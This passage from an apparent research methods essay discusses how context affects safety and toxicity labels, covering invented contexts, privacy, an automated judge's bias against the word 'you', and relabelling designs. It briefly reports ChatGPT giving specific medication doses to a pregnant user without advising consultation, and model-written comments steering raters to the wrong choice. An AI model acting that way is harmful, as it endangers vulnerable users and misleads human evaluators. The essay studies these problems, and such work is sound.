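When the real context is unavailable, researchers can ask annotators to label the target under several invented contexts. Malaviya and colleagues used model-written questions that came with sets of possible answers, and 251 people checked these sets for 154 user queries. A majority considered about 90% of the sets realistic (a person could plausibly give any of the answers), 80% diverse and 75% complete (the set covered enough of the possible answers).

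*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) reports an even better result. Two annotators checked 88 model-written changes to a scenario and judged all of them plausible. "Plausible" only meant that a change was coherent with the original scenario and didn't require impossible facts. With 88 examples, the true share of incoherent changes could still be as high as about 3%.

None of these checks measures how common the invented situations are. For a user who wants help with a pumpkin pie, Malaviya and colleagues' models generated five answers about diet: no restrictions, gluten-free, dairy-free, vegan and low-sugar. Each answer is realistic, but giving all five equal weight would imply that 80% of people who bake pumpkin pies have a dietary restriction.

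The professionals who wrote profiles for Kempermann and colleagues may know what clients' lives are like, but the profiles don't represent actual users either, because they are split equally across levels of vulnerability.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used real conversations from four countries in the Global South. An automated judge scored the same conversations with and without the health profile that had built up for each user. With the profile, it gave lower safety scores and rated harm as more likely, more severe and less well guarded against. This makes it less likely that Kempermann and colleagues found a similar result only because their profiles were invented. However, the judge's instructions also differed between the two conditions, since it had to summarise the profile when it was given one.

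### Privacy and misleading context

Real context can expose private information. In one of the health conversations, ChatGPT gave specific medication doses to a pregnant user without advising her to consult a professional. An annotator has to know about the pregnancy to judge that reply, but doesn't need her name or her whole medical history.

Projects can often remove private details without losing the context that matters. *ToxiREX* covered each user's name with a coloured box, so annotators could still see who was replying to whom. Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals per topic to rank 14 facts about a user by their importance for safe advice. A project could use such a ranking to show annotators only the few most relevant facts. An unusual combination of facts can still identify someone, so the project may also have to withhold the stored context when it publishes the labels.

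More context can also make a label worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which raters chose between two replies to a user who had asked, "Have there been studies on the opposite?" The original participant preferred reply A, as did all three raters who worked without help. The raters who were shown model-written comments all chose reply B. One comment was that A's questions about a movie "seem out of place without prior context", so the model had apparently treated its own lack of context as a fault in the reply. The paper gives one other case in which every assisted rater was wrong and every unassisted rater was right, but the researchers picked both cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

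A project should show annotators facts without comments on what they imply, to reduce the risk of steering them. The writer of an invented context often has a particular label in mind, and annotators shouldn't know which one.

Irrelevant context did little harm to the automated judges that Alloula and colleagues tested, but even relevant context may not correct a judge's bias. Yue and Vance found that Anthropic's Haiku tends to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. It labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human annotator, the figures were 6% and 10%.

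Replies deeper in a thread use "you" more often, so Haiku's labels make conversations appear to grow more toxic as they continue, although the human labels show a slight decline. Giving Haiku the previous comment increased this false trend among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of depth.

### Testing an existing dataset

A project whose existing labels were made without context can relabel a random sample to measure how much context changes the labels. It could, for example, give each of 1,000 items to four panels of three annotators, two with context and two without. All the panels should get the same question, and the context should be whatever the project could realistically provide in future. Having two panels in each condition lets the project measure how much labels differ even when annotators see the same information.

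The same people can work in both conditions, as they did in the YouTube experiment, but nobody should judge the same item twice. The Wikipedia experiment used two entirely separate groups, which made the work very slow. The relabelling test would need at least 12 annotators, since each item gets 12 judgements. Each annotator should alternate between short batches with and without context, so that neither condition always comes first.

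For yes-or-no labels, researchers count the items on which both panels without context gave one label and both panels with context gave the other. They then subtract half the number of items on which the two panels in each condition disagreed with each other. This removes the flips that chance alone would produce and gives the same result as subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate.

If 50 items flipped cleanly and the panels disagreed in both conditions on another ten, the estimate would be 45 items, or 4.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. At the rates Madhyastha and colleagues paid, the 12,000 judgements would cost $540. Larger panels would cost more but would detect smaller effects of context on how people vote.

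If toxic items are rare, a random sample will contain few of them. The project can then relabel more of the items that seem likely to depend on context, as long as it knows each item's chance of selection. Suppose a predictor flags 1,000 of 10,000 comments, and researchers relabel 500 of the flagged comments and 500 of the other 9,000. Each flagged comment in the sample represents two comments, and each of the others represents 18. If context changes 100 flagged labels and five others, after allowing for noise, the estimate for the whole dataset is

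100 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 290 labels

or 2.9%. Without the weights, it would be 10.5%. Nearly a third of the estimated changes are in comments the predictor didn't flag, so relabelling only the flagged ones would have missed them.

Yue and Vance use the same principle to check trends in automated labels against human ones. Software chooses, with known probabilities, which comments people label. Yue and Vance prove that their estimates of certain trends remain unbiased even if the software's labels are badly wrong. In simulations, their margins of error were about 25% smaller than those of an existing method that used the same predictions but sampled comments uniformly.

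Automated labels need a repeat run too. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel a sample of about 60,000 comments, 2.4% of its labels changed. But a repeat run only measures inconsistency. Haiku's bias about "you" would appear in both runs, so a project also needs some human labels to detect it.

The test also shows where context is worth paying for. If context changes very few labels, the project can keep the existing ones and spend the money on more annotators for borderline items. If most of the changes are in replies, the project can collect new labels with context for the replies only.
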